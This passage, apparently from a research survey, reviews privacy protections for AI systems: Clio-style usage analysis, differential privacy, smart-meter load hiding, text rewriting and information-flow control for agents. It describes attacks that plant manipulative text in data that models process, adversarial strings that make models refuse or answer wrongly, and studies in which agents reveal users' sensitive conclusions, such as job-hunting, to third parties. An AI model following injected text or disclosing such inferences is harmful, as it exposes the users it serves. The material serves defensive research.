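4. A model gives each remaining group a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model reads the summaries and removes any that contain private information.

Clio shows analysts only the summaries and statistics about each group. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics in 19,476 invented conversations with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

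The minimum group size is a fixed rule, but the instructions to omit private details work only if the models follow them. Tamkin and colleagues did not offer a formal guarantee because such guarantees are difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions.

In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers use the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations but saw only categories and percentages, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They identified no users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially.

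Those specialists worked only from the published results. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attacker who also adds conversations to the data. The attacker knows a few facts about the target and writes many similar conversations, which also contain text meant to manipulate the models that process them. If the system groups the target's conversation with these, the group reaches the minimum size even though the attacker wrote everything else in it. The target is then exposed, as in the differencing attack, because the attacker knows all the other records.

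Researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease. Answering only when confident, the attacker named a disease for 17% of targets when Claude models ran the system and 65% when Qwen models did. Nearly all of these answers were right.

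The attack weakened as the dataset grew. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, it found the disease of only 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. But it was right about all of them, whereas educated guesses about the same people were right 53% of the time. The model that audits summaries did not help. In one test, it flagged none of the 163 summaries that exposed the target's disease, often because they contained no names or other obvious identifiers.

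Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult in practice, because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards, takes a random sample from a very large number of conversations, and has staff review the results. Annamalai and colleagues respond that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn a study's details in advance. They accept that an attacker might need to plant millions of conversations, but say that this can be automated.

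The practical risk to an ordinary user therefore seems low at present, but mainly because it is hard to get enough planted conversations into the sample. Once those conversations were there, the models meant to remove private details often failed.

### Summaries with a formal guarantee

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) redesigns this kind of system so that its privacy guarantee does not depend on how well a model follows instructions. The system uses a differentially private method to find the centers of groups of similar conversations, then adds noise to each group's size and drops the small groups. A model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. A model then writes the summary from those keywords alone.

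The total budget is the sum of three parts:

ε = ε(centers) + ε(sizes) + ε(keywords).

The privacy budget for keywords does not grow with the number of groups, because each conversation belongs to only one group. Writing the summary uses no additional privacy budget, because the model that writes it has no access to the conversations. Even a very capable model, or one that an attacker had manipulated, could not recover more from the keywords than the noise allows. If the system builds the list of keywords from the same private conversations, that step needs its own share of the budget.

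Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on this design with very weak privacy settings. With ε = 25, the share of confident answers that were right fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models. With ε = 50, it was between 58% and 100%. The guarantee at ε = 25 allows the odds to change by a factor of up to 72 billion, so the noise protected people much better in this test than the guarantee requires, though a different attack might do better.

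The noise also makes the summaries less useful. Annamalai and colleagues point out that the system covers fewer topics even at weak privacy settings. The system's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation, not to each user, so someone who discusses an illness in twenty conversations has much weaker protection.

Google uses a simpler design in Recorder, its app for recording and transcribing speech. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a language model sorts opted-in users' transcripts into topics such as reminders and business meetings. The model runs inside secure hardware that hides the transcripts from Google. Only a noisy count for each topic leaves the hardware, with ε = 1 for everything that one user contributes.

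Google's developers can change the model's instructions freely, because the system adds noise to the counts whatever question the model answers. Even a question written to single out one user would produce a count that barely depended on that user. Protection of the transcripts themselves depends on the hardware, which has known weaknesses. Gascón and Raykova add encryption to protect the data if the hardware fails.

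### Keeping a budget over a long session

An agent usually asks a series of questions, choosing each one after seeing the previous answer. Suppose a supplier's agent investigates a rise in demand among 1,000 homes and asks for 200 different totals. To stay within a privacy budget of ε = 1, it can use only 0.005 of the budget on each answer. Each total is around 200 kilowatt-hours, but the noise added to it then has a standard deviation of about 1,400.

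The system could instead set the accuracy the task needs and use as little of the privacy budget as possible on each answer. It would still have to stop answering once the budget ran out, perhaps in the middle of the investigation.

Lahjouji and Colaco call tracking a privacy budget across a whole session an open problem. Adding up the budgets of a fixed series of noisy totals is easy, but an agent may also read a document, save a note and message another agent. No current method combines privacy budgets, access permissions and protections for retrieved documents into one guarantee.

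Memory makes it unclear when a session ends. If a supplier gives its agent a new privacy budget of 1 every morning and the agent remembers its earlier answers, the combined budget after 30 days is 30. The total is also 30 if 30 agents each receive a budget of 1 for the same homes and share their results. The system therefore has to track one budget for the data, instead of one for each agent or session.

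Anthropic avoids some of this risk by drawing a new random sample for each study, and says it would reconsider the risk if it ran several studies on one sample. Separate samples make it harder to follow a person from one study to the next. But they don't reset a formal privacy budget, because the same person may appear in more than one sample.

Creating a set of artificial documents with differential privacy uses the privacy budget once, and an agent can then search the documents any number of times without using more. Lahjouji and Colaco describe methods for doing this. The documents preserve common patterns but cannot reliably reproduce a fact that appears in only one person's records.

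Differentially private retrieval has the same limit. An agent searches real documents, but its answer must be almost equally likely with or without any one of them. It could report common customer complaints, but not what a particular customer wrote. *Private information retrieval*, despite the similar name, keeps the operator of a document store from learning which document an agent requested. It does not limit what the agent learns from reading that document.

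### When the task concerns one person

The billing agent needs the usage figure for one particular home. A total over a thousand homes doesn't provide that figure, and a total over one home is that home's reading.

Differential privacy can't keep a home's usage private and still produce an accurate bill, because it adds noise so that one home's data barely affects the result. Suppose a bill depends on whether a home used 90 or 250 kilowatt-hours last month, and the agent considers both equally likely at first. With ε = 1, it could choose the right figure at most 73% of the time. A larger ε would make the bill more reliable, but would also make it easier to infer that the family was away. A home could use a battery to add noise to what the meter records, but the supplier would still need an accurate total to charge for.

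A supplier can still use these methods to reduce the number of agents that hold individual readings. An agent that forecasts demand or handles settlement could receive only noisy totals, while a separate agent reads one customer's data to answer a question about a bill. But once the billing agent has opened the customer's file, neither method limits what it can infer from that file, and published statistics about other homes may make its inferences more accurate.

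## Disguising the data

A household that has to send meter readings to its electricity supplier can still change their pattern by using a battery or a controllable appliance, which researchers call load hiding. Unlike adding noise to provide a formal privacy guarantee, load hiding can leave the home's total roughly correct, so the supplier can still bill accurately. People can similarly disguise text by rewording a message so that a language model guesses wrongly about its author.

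### Levelling the load

Suppose a home draws 0.3 kilowatts for 50 minutes of an hour and 3 kilowatts for the other 10, while somebody cooks. It uses 0.5 kilowatt-hours during the cooking and 0.25 during the rest of the hour, for a total of 0.75. If the home has a battery, the meter can record a steady 0.75 kilowatts for the whole hour.

| Part of the hour | Home draws | Battery | Meter records |
|---|---|---|---|
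| 50 quiet minutes | 0.3 kW | Charges at 0.45 kW | 0.75 kW |
| 10 minutes of cooking | 3 kW | Supplies 2.25 kW | 0.75 kW |

The battery stores 0.375 kilowatt-hours in the quiet part and supplies the same amount during the peak. Real batteries lose at least 20% of the energy they store, according to Chen, Irwin and colleagues in *Combined Heat and Privacy*. With a 20% loss, the steady level would have to be 0.84 kilowatts, and the household would pay for an extra 0.09 kilowatt-hours. If the cooking came first, the battery would need to be charged already.

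Chen and colleagues tried two battery methods on a day of one-minute readings from a real home. Levelling, with a 6 kilowatt-hour battery, kept the readings as close as possible to a target. Stepping, with a battery of only 0.5 kilowatt-hours, turned the load into a few broad steps to remove the small changes that identify appliances. Their threshold rule for detecting occupancy had a Matthews coefficient, where 0 is no better than guessing, of 0.78 on the original readings, 0.74 after levelling and 0.42 after stepping. The levelling battery tended to run out during the busy hours that showed people were home.

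At the lead-acid prices Chen and colleagues used, the larger battery would have cost $708 a year, about half the average American electricity bill. Many households now buy a battery for other reasons, such as storing solar power, and can use it for privacy at little extra cost. *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and an Energy Storage Device* (Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor, 2017) lists home batteries that held between 2 and 19.4 kilowatt-hours.

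None of these could hide a long holiday. In the billing example, the family's use fell from 9 kilowatt-hours a day to 3 for two weeks, a total drop of 84 kilowatt-hours. An empty 13.5 kilowatt-hour battery could make up the difference by charging, but it would be full in little more than two days. The family could hide its absence by running a heater on a timer to use the missing 84 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $10 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour.

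### Moving appliances to other times

Levelling also removes information that a household may want to share, for instance with a service that advises on saving energy. Bovornkeeratiroj, Iyengar and colleagues, in *RepEL*, try to keep that information and hide only the timing. When somebody starts the dishwasher, the battery powers it, so the meter records nothing unusual. A small computer stores the dishwasher's power curve. The next day, at a random time, the battery charges along the same curve, and the meter records what looks like a dishwasher running.

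In simulations of 19 Texas homes with a 13.5 kilowatt-hour battery, this moved appliance use by 19 hours on average. In nearly two-thirds of the homes, the battery completely hid more than 90% of appliance runs. Dryers were among the hardest to hide because they use so much energy. For the median dryer, 5.3% of runs remained at least partly visible. With a battery twice the size, that fell to 0.7%.

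Bovornkeeratiroj and colleagues also tested occupancy detection in four Swiss homes. The threshold rule's coefficient was between 0.03 and 0.11 in three of them and 0.33 in the fourth, where people were home so much that there were few empty hours to fill. The stepping method did slightly better, with coefficients between −0.04 and 0.07, although its coefficient had been 0.42 in the earlier test. Battery size may explain the difference, since RepEL's tests normally used a battery 27 times as large as the earlier test's 0.5 kilowatt-hour battery.

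The leak rate counts only the runs that the battery failed to cover, not what a supplier could work out by knowing the method. Since each day's appliances reappear in the next day's readings, almost no activity in one day's readings would suggest that the house had been empty the day before.

### Heating water while nobody is home

An electric water heater can shift more energy than most home batteries. Chen and colleagues describe a 50-gallon heater that uses 13.5 kilowatt-hours a day, in a country where the average home uses about 24. The household has to heat the water anyway, so heating it at a different time costs almost nothing.

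A heater can't return electricity, so it can only raise the reading. Chen and colleagues' controller spreads out some of the heating to fill dips in the load. When the residents' phones show that everyone has left, it also imitates activity by varying the heater's power to copy bursts of use recorded in the same home at about the same time of day. It changes each burst by up to 5% so that an observer can't spot exact repeats.

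In a simulated summer week, this cut the threshold rule's coefficient from 0.44 to 0.045 without the hot water running out. A long absence would still show, because a tank already full of hot water needs little heating. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the controller in a real house, but with 18 dimmer switches instead of a heater.

In *Preventing Occupancy Detection From Smart Meters*, a longer version of the work, Chen and colleagues added attackers that learn from records of when the home was occupied.

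| Attacker | Coefficient without the defense | Coefficient with a 50-gallon heater |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 0.44 | 0.045 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.51 | 0.081 |
| Support vector machine | about 0.38 | 0.259 |

The support vector machine, which learns a boundary between occupied and empty periods, kept about two-thirds of its original score. Another classifier, which compares each period with the most similar one in its training data, improved again when the tank grew to 80 or 100 gallons. The larger tanks added so much false activity to the empty periods that those periods looked busier than the occupied ones, so the classifier learned to treat high use as a sign that nobody was home.

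### Inserting appliances that never ran

Zhang and Mustafa (2026) present a defense against load disaggregation in *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy*. From the UK-DALE recordings of one British house, they took ten short runs of kettles, toasters, microwaves and similar appliances. A controller decides when to replay one of these runs through a battery. Charging the battery along the recorded curve makes the meter show an appliance that never ran, while discharging it subtracts that curve from the real load.

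The controller learns by trial and error, without access to the attackers it will face. During training, a separate neural network tries to reconstruct the home's true load from the disguised one. The controller earns a reward equal to

error on the disguised load − error on the original load,

so it learns to insert appliances where they cause the most confusion.

Zhang and Mustafa tested it against six disaggregation methods, from simple optimization and a factorial hidden Markov model to BERT4NILM. With an 8 kilowatt-hour battery, the average F1 score fell by 79% on UK-DALE, from 0.77 to 0.16, and by 80% on REDD, from 0.49 to 0.10. These results cover one day in one house per dataset. On other days and in other houses, the fall ranged from 32% to 94%.

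A smaller battery protected the UK-DALE house much less.

| Battery capacity | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|
| 2 kWh | 33% |
| 4 kWh | 42% |
| 8 kWh | 79% |
| 12 kWh | 83% |

Limiting the 8 kilowatt-hour battery's throughput to 2 kilowatt-hours a day reduced the fall to 24%. In the main test the battery saved money, even after allowing for wear, because it charged when electricity was cheap and discharged when it was expensive. But the simulation assumed the battery lost no energy.

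### Attackers who know about the disguise

All six attackers in that test were trained on ordinary readings. Zhang and Mustafa did not retrain any of them on disguised data, and leave such tests to future work. The results therefore show how a supplier fares if it doesn't know about the defense or does nothing about it.

An adaptive attacker knows the defense and adjusts to it. A supplier could take load traces from homes with submeters, run the defense on them in simulation, and train a new network on the disguised traces, for which it would know the right answers. It could do this without help from the household it wanted to study. If every customer's battery used the same ten recordings, as all of Zhang and Mustafa's tests did, the supplier could also search for those ten shapes. Nobody knows how much of the 79% would remain against such an attacker.

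The billing example shows how a disguise can fool an attacker trained on the original data and still inform one retrained on the disguised data. Low readings originally occurred in 90% of empty half hours and 20% of occupied ones. Suppose a heater adds enough false activity to cut the rate in empty half hours to 10%. Of 1,000 half hours, 400 are empty and 40 of those have low readings, compared with 120 of the 600 occupied ones. An attacker who still takes a low reading to mean "empty" is right only 25% of the time, which looks like excellent protection. But a retrained attacker learns that a low reading raises the probability that somebody is home from 60% to 75%. A low reading would be useless as evidence only if it occurred in exactly 20% of empty half hours, the same rate as in occupied ones.

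A capable agent makes adapting easier because it could read the published method, write the simulation and retrain the detector itself. The household would need to assume that its supplier will adapt.

### Noise aimed at one detector

Small changes to a neural network's input can cause large errors if somebody chooses them with that network in mind. Yilmaz and Siraj (2020), in *Avoiding Occupancy Detection from Smart Meter using Adversarial Machine Learning*, used this against a network that detected occupancy from one-second readings in five Swiss homes. For each reading x, they calculated the noise

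δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ c(M, x, y)),

where c is the error of the detector M when the true answer is y. The gradient ∇ₓ shows whether raising or lowering the reading would increase that error, and ε sets the size of the change. To keep bills correct, the meter subtracts the noise from one reading and adds it to the next.

Yilmaz and Siraj measured the detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random occupied moment above a random empty one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one home in summer, altering the meter's readings lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.51. In an example with the same noise setting, the meter lowered one reading from 6.58 watts to 6.33 and raised the next by 0.25 watts. Ordinary random noise changed the readings more but lowered this home's AUC only to 0.85.

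Noise of a quarter of a watt is too small to hide whether a family is home, but it can fool one detector by exploiting a weakness in it. Yilmaz and Siraj calculated the noise using the same detector they tested it on. They argue that such noise often fools other networks too, but leave testing this to later work.

An attacker could also remove this noise by adding up each pair of readings. The noise cancels over every two seconds, so the sums are the true two-second totals. One-minute and half-hourly totals contain no noise, and occupancy detectors work well on them.

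The method also requires the meter to report false readings. Giaconi and colleagues point out that the company running the local network could put its own sensor on the line and see the real load. A battery or a water heater would disguise that sensor's readings too, because it changes the electricity the home draws.

### Rankings that depend on the measure

Many load-hiding studies calculate how much the disguised load differs from the original instead of testing it against an attacker. Arzamasov and Böhm (2024), in *Evaluating Privacy Measures for Load Hiding*, compared 25 measures of this difference. They set seven requirements, for example that a measure should show more privacy as noise increases, and the least privacy when the load hasn't changed. Only five of the measures met at least six requirements.

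Even those five often ranked disguises differently, and only two of them gave the same ranking. Arzamasov and Böhm show why with an invented home that has four devices, each running six hours a day. The first draws between 0 and 1 kilowatts, the second between 1 and 2, and so on. The table compares three disguises by two of the measures. The coefficient of determination measures how well a straight line relates the disguised load to the real one. In both columns, lower numbers mean more privacy.

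| What the meter records | Coefficient of determination | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A random value from 0 to 4 kW | 0 | 0.04 |
| A random value from the running device's own band | 0.88 | 2 |
| The same, with the bands of devices 2 and 4 swapped | 0.07 | 2 |

The swap protects the household almost as well as pure noise when measured by the coefficient, but gives no protection when measured by mutual information. The mutual information is two bits, exactly enough to identify one of four devices. An attacker who doesn't know about the swap would mistake device 2 for device 4, but one who knows about it can reverse it.

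Arzamasov and Böhm recommend a form of mutual information for judging whether a disguise hides appliance use. They did not test other information a load may reveal, such as occupancy. Mutual information is also difficult to estimate from real data. The usual method sorts readings into bins, and on one set of real homes the median estimate rose from 0.06 to 0.40 when they used 40 bins instead of 10, so two studies that report "leakage" may not be comparable.

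Chen and colleagues found that such indirect measures did not reliably predict how a real disaggregation algorithm performed. Earlier work had judged both levelling and stepping favorably by indirect measures, but levelling with a 12 kilowatt-hour battery raised the algorithm's error from 0.95 to only 1.24, and stepping barely changed it. An error of 1 means the mistakes add up to as much electricity as the home used, so the algorithm was performing badly before anyone disguised the load. A better algorithm might have given a different ranking.

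### Every attacker, or only those tested

The strongest load-hiding results hold for every attacker. Giaconi and colleagues measure the leakage rate

lim (1/n) I(Xⁿ; Yⁿ) as n → ∞,

where Xⁿ is the home's true use over n periods and Yⁿ is what the meter records. The formula doesn't mention the attacker's algorithm or computing power. If a battery keeps the rate low, even an ideal observer learns little per reading on average, and retraining can't change that.

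The proof still depends on a model of the home. Giaconi and colleagues assume that demand in one period is independent of demand in the next, which isn't true of real households. They also assume that the battery stores only renewable energy. They consider a supplier that knows how much renewable energy the home produced, but a supplier's agent may have many other kinds of auxiliary information.

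A low average can also hide a serious disclosure. A rate of 0.01 bits per half hour adds up to about 175 bits a year, and one bit is enough to show whether the family was away in August.

Measured protection applies to particular attackers. The theory of usable information that Xu and colleagues published in 2020 gives a precise way to describe it. For a family V of prediction methods, the usable information in readings X about an attribute Y is

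I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction error that any method in V can achieve without the readings, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with them. Xu and colleagues measure error by how little probability a method gives to the right answer. If V contains every possible method, the difference between H_V(Y) and H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information.

In the home with four devices, an observer who can only fit straight lines learns almost nothing from the swapped readings, but one who can learn a separate answer for each power band gets the full two bits. The table's two columns differ because the coefficient of determination measures what the first observer can learn, while mutual information measures what an ideal observer can learn.

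A test against six networks similarly shows only how much information those six can use. A stronger model belongs to a larger family, so it may recover more from the same readings. The household can improve its disguise for next year, but the supplier will still have the earlier readings.

### Disguising what people write

Writers face the same choice between removing information and confusing a particular reader. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two for people who post online.

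The first part of their defense rewrites the post. A language model receives the text and a question such as where the author lives, and the software notes which words the model gives most weight. The software also prompts a model to guess the answer and explain its reasoning step by step. A rewriting model then uses the list of words and the explanation to change the passages that revealed the answer, and the process repeats. For the Melbourne blogger described earlier, the rewriting model might replace "hook turn" with "traffic light".

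The second part leaves the post unchanged and adds a string of text meant to make the model refuse to answer. A search program changes a few pieces of the string at random and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to start its answer with "I" and then continue with a refusal such as "cannot". Some models answer anyway, so Yan and colleagues also designed strings that push the model towards a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman.

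Together, the two parts reduced correct guesses by open models from around 50% to below 5%. That is far below chance for an attribute such as sex, because refusals count as failed guesses. The drop therefore partly reflects models declining to answer rather than the removal of clues. Anyone who noticed the odd string could delete it and ask again. The search also requires the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, so for closed models Yan and colleagues could use only the rewriting.

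Rewriting protects for longer because it removes clues from the text. If a post no longer mentions a hook turn, even a much better model can't recover that clue, although it may find others that the rewriting model missed.

People are not good at disguising data by hand. In *Beyond PII* (2025), Synthia Wang and colleagues asked 240 people in the United States to judge what a language model could infer from short texts and then to rewrite them. Participants were only slightly better than chance at predicting the inferences. Their rewrites blocked the inferences in 28% of cases, which was better than a specialized privacy tool but worse than ChatGPT.

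The most common approach, paraphrasing, was also the least effective. This makes sense because a paraphrase keeps the meaning, which often contains the clue. For example, the paraphrase "The hook turn took forever" still suggests that the writer is in Melbourne. Making the text more general or ambiguous worked better. Asking ChatGPT to do the rewriting protects the writer from later readers, but it requires giving the original text to another company's model. Running a model on the writer's own computer would avoid that.

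## Tracking what an agent can combine

Two pieces of data that nobody would think to withhold or disguise can together reveal a secret. Suppose Rosa lives alone and has a home assistant, an AI agent that runs her heating and arranges her transport. The heating records show she is out every Monday, Wednesday and Friday morning. A taxi booking shows a trip to a hospital. Each fact has many possible explanations, but together they suggest dialysis, which filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Patients who have it in hospital usually go three times a week on fixed days.

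An invented example shows how much combining the two signs adds. Of 10,000 people, 20 have dialysis on those three mornings, and all 20 show both signs. Among the rest, 3% are out on those mornings for other reasons, such as part-time work, and 4% have a taxi booking to a hospital. If the two signs are independent among them, about 12 of them show both.

| What the agent knows | People who match | Share who have dialysis |
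|---|---|---|
| Out on those mornings | 319 | 6% |
| Taxi to a hospital | 419 | 5% |
| Both | 32 | 63% |

As in the billing example, permission checks don't prevent the inference, because the assistant needs both sources for its work. Surapani and colleagues count such inferences as a form of "authority drift", in which an agent's effective permissions grow beyond what anyone granted.

### Auditing queries

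Database researchers have studied this "inference problem" since the 1970s. In query auditing, the database logs its answers and, before giving a new one, checks whether it would reveal a protected value when combined with the log. Each total is an equation, so the database refuses any total that would let the user solve for one person's value. This blocks differencing attacks that use only the database's own answers.

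A refusal can reveal the secret it is meant to protect. Suppose a database records how many hospital trips Rosa and her neighbors Sam and Tom each made last month, and protects the individual numbers. An agent asks for the highest of the three, and the answer is 13, about as many as a dialysis patient would make. It then asks for the highest among Sam and Tom. If that is also 13, the database can answer, because the agent won't know which of them made the trips. If it is lower, the answer would prove that Rosa made 13 trips, so the database refuses. An agent that knows this rule learns Rosa's number from the refusal.

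Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed a remedy in 2005. Without looking at the true answer, the database refuses a question if any possible answer would expose somebody. The agent can predict these refusals, so it learns nothing from them. But the database now refuses the question about Sam and Tom even when Sam made the 13 trips. Adding noise to every answer, as differential privacy does, avoids such refusals but makes the answers less accurate.

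### The Chinese Wall rule

In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash formalized a rule from financial firms. A consultant may read the confidential files of either of two competing banks, but after reading one bank's files, they may not read the other's. The consultant's access therefore depends on what they have already read as well as on their job.

Rosa could put her heating records and taxi bookings in one conflict group. Once the assistant had read the heating records, it would lose access to the bookings. Unlike most controls, this prevents the agent from drawing the conclusion however capable it is, as long as it can't get the missing fact elsewhere. Brewer and Nash restricted writing as well as reading, because otherwise an agent that had read the heating records could leave a note for one that had read the bookings.

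The rule is inconvenient for Rosa, who would need separate agents for heating and transport. Somebody also has to foresee each dangerous combination of sources. Twenty sources form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more.

Some newer systems for language-model agents can express similar rules. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool's rules require that a certain event has not yet happened. All branches of the agent's work share one log of events, so the agent can't escape the rule by handing part of the job to a copy of itself.

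### A censor that models the user

Controlled query evaluation relies on a program called a censor, which keeps a model of what the user knows and can deduce. Biskup and Bonatti, in *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, require protection to hold even if users reason from prior knowledge and earlier answers. In outline, it works like this:

1. A policy lists the secrets, here "Rosa has dialysis".
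2. The censor keeps a record K of what the user knew at the start and every answer since.
3. For each new question, it checks whether K and the true answer together imply a secret.
4. If they do, it refuses or gives a false answer.

Suppose K contains Rosa's absences and a general rule that these absences plus a hospital taxi mean dialysis. The agent asks whether her taxi goes to a hospital. "Yes" would complete the inference, while "no" would be harmless. If the censor refused only when the true answer was "yes", the refusal would mean "yes". So it has to refuse question q whenever either answer would imply a secret s:

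K ∪ {q} ⊨ s or K ∪ {not q} ⊨ s,

where ⊨ means "logically implies".

A database may also have no information about the taxi. In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert show that the censor cannot always admit this. If it did, a refusal would show that a booking exists, so the censor must sometimes refuse even when no booking is on file.

False answers avoid these revealing refusals, but the censor has to keep its lies consistent. Suppose it truthfully confirms that Rosa is having either dialysis or chemotherapy, both of which are secret. If the agent then asks about each in turn, the censor has to deny both, and the agent will notice the contradiction. To prevent this, the censor has to deny the original statement too. Lies also cause trouble when an agent acts on them. If the censor says that Rosa has no taxi booked to the hospital, the agent may book a second one.

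*Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) gives a strict test for such systems, which is that their answers must match those from a database that contains no secrets. In Rosa's case, the agent should get the same answers it would get about a woman who spends those mornings at a pottery class.

This protection depends on how the censor models what the user knows. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (2015) represents users' background knowledge as an ontology, a formal list of concepts and rules. If the ontology omitted the usual dialysis schedule, the censor would answer both questions about Rosa truthfully. A language model has already learned that schedule, along with far more general knowledge than anyone could write down.

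Most of this knowledge is also uncertain. In the example, the two signs together make dialysis 63% likely, but they don't logically imply it. A censor that uses strict logic must either treat the rule as certain or ignore it.

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written rules with a language model. Before an agent sends anything, the model estimates what the recipient already knows and could infer. It then trims the message, blocks it or asks the user. In tests on sequences of about six tasks each, this raised the share completed without a detected privacy violation by 22 to 55 percentage points. The model can draw on general knowledge that no list of rules would contain, but the method loses the logical guarantee.

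### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data that specifies who may receive it. Anything computed from several pieces carries their combined restrictions, so there is no need to predict what anyone might infer.

| Data | Who may receive it |
|---|---|
| Heating records | Rosa, her daughter, the heating company |
| Taxi booking | Rosa, her daughter, the taxi firm |
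| Anything the assistant writes after reading both | Rosa, her daughter |

If the assistant then tries to tell the taxi firm about Rosa's dialysis, software outside the model compares the recipient with the label and blocks the message. It would do so even if nobody had connected those mornings with dialysis.

Kravchenko and colleagues write a label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of permitted readers and t is how far the system trusts the source. Labels combine as

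(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

The trust level guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. An agent that has read an untrusted page can't then use a tool that requires trusted input.

Software can often trace which variables in an ordinary program contributed to a result. A language model reads its whole context together, so it is hard to tell which parts influenced a sentence it writes. The cautious solution is to give everything the agent writes the combined label of everything it has read.

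The system must also check the label that an action would produce. One of Kravchenko and colleagues' test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. Checking only the agent's current label would allow the email, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. Their system adds the ledger's label before deciding whether to allow the action, then checks the tool's actual output before the agent can read it.

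An agent's choices can also leak secrets. If the assistant sends the taxi firm a reminder at seven on dialysis days and at nine on other days, the time reveals the secret even though the message doesn't mention it. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the confidentiality guarantee of FIDES, an earlier system for labelling agents' data, does not cover leaks of this kind.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) also tracks these dependencies, and keeps labels on results that the agent stores for later requests. A planning model writes the whole plan before any tool runs. It receives descriptions of stored results but never their contents, and software checks every flow in the plan before executing it.

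| System and test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| SPA, single requests | 0.0% | 29.0% (53.0% without label checks) |
| SPA, linked requests | 0.2% | 35.3% (62.5% without label checks) |
| APPA, security test tasks | 0% | 64–77% |
| APPA, office workflows | 0% | 87–91% |

Most of SPA's loss came from checks on trust, because many ordinary tasks require the agent to act on outside information. APPA did better partly because it suggests ways around a block, such as getting approval for one specific action. But the two systems were evaluated on different tests, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

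The attack figures also need a comparison with undefended agents. SPA's single-request test was AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks with hidden malicious instructions. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), every model resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks used, even with no policy enforced. Kravchenko and colleagues avoided AgentDojo for this reason. In their own tests, attacks on comparable unprotected agents succeeded 30 to 69% of the time. But all these tests measure how often an attacker can hijack an agent, not how often the agent reveals something like Rosa's dialysis while doing its normal work.

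*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) adds a check on content. Its checker receives the outgoing message along with every record the message might derive from, so it can catch a paraphrase such as "she has treatment three mornings a week". It returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", because an explanation could leak the secret. An agent might still learn something from which messages the checker blocks, as it might from a database's refusals.

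How well labels work depends on who writes them. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) had language models label 105 invented documents, mostly clinical and office records. The models assigned the right sensitivity level to 78 to 86% of the documents, but some listed the right permitted readers for as few as 23%. Relabelling the documents five times with the same request changed 13 to 124 of 2,520 access decisions, depending on the model. Thornton and colleagues therefore want accountable people to write the policy.

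### How often agents reveal combinations

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, studied agents that nobody was attacking. In their example, a user asks for an expense report. The agent finds a restaurant bill, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter, and a web search about non-compete agreements. It then tells the user's manager, in a report, that the user may be looking for another job.

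Qiao and colleagues tested six models on 1,000 invented cases in which the sources needed for the task also contained clues to a sensitive conclusion. The models completed 98.0% of the tasks and revealed the conclusion in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion required two sources to 93.4% when it required five. Because every case contained the clues by design, these figures don't show how often such leaks happen in ordinary use.

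An agent with memory can also combine facts from different conversations. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A later session includes a public directory that links the code to a counseling program at a particular clinic. When the user asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent may mention the counseling.

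They tested six memory systems on 288 such cases, using a small language model to write the answers. The model stated the complete secret in 5.9 to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, compared with 22.9% when it could reread every conversation. Memory systems sometimes lose or fail to retrieve a clue, which probably explains part of the difference. But they also caused new leaks. With one system, 15 of the 40 cases that leaked had not leaked when the model had the full history.

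Removing the clues that linked the records could change whether the secret appeared in the model's output, even when every sensitive detail was still visible. A filter that searches memory for sensitive words would miss the risk from these clues.

Clues may also be split between agents. Suppose one agent runs Rosa's heating, another books her taxis, and an outsider questions both. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested three main ways for such agents to decide what to answer, using 119 scenarios with both harmful and harmless combinations of clues.

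| How the agents decided | Sensitive queries blocked | Harmless tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about each query alone | 31–39% (two of three models) | 64–76% |
| Estimating what the asker knows and wants | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Sharing query histories and voting | 86–90% | 66–70% |

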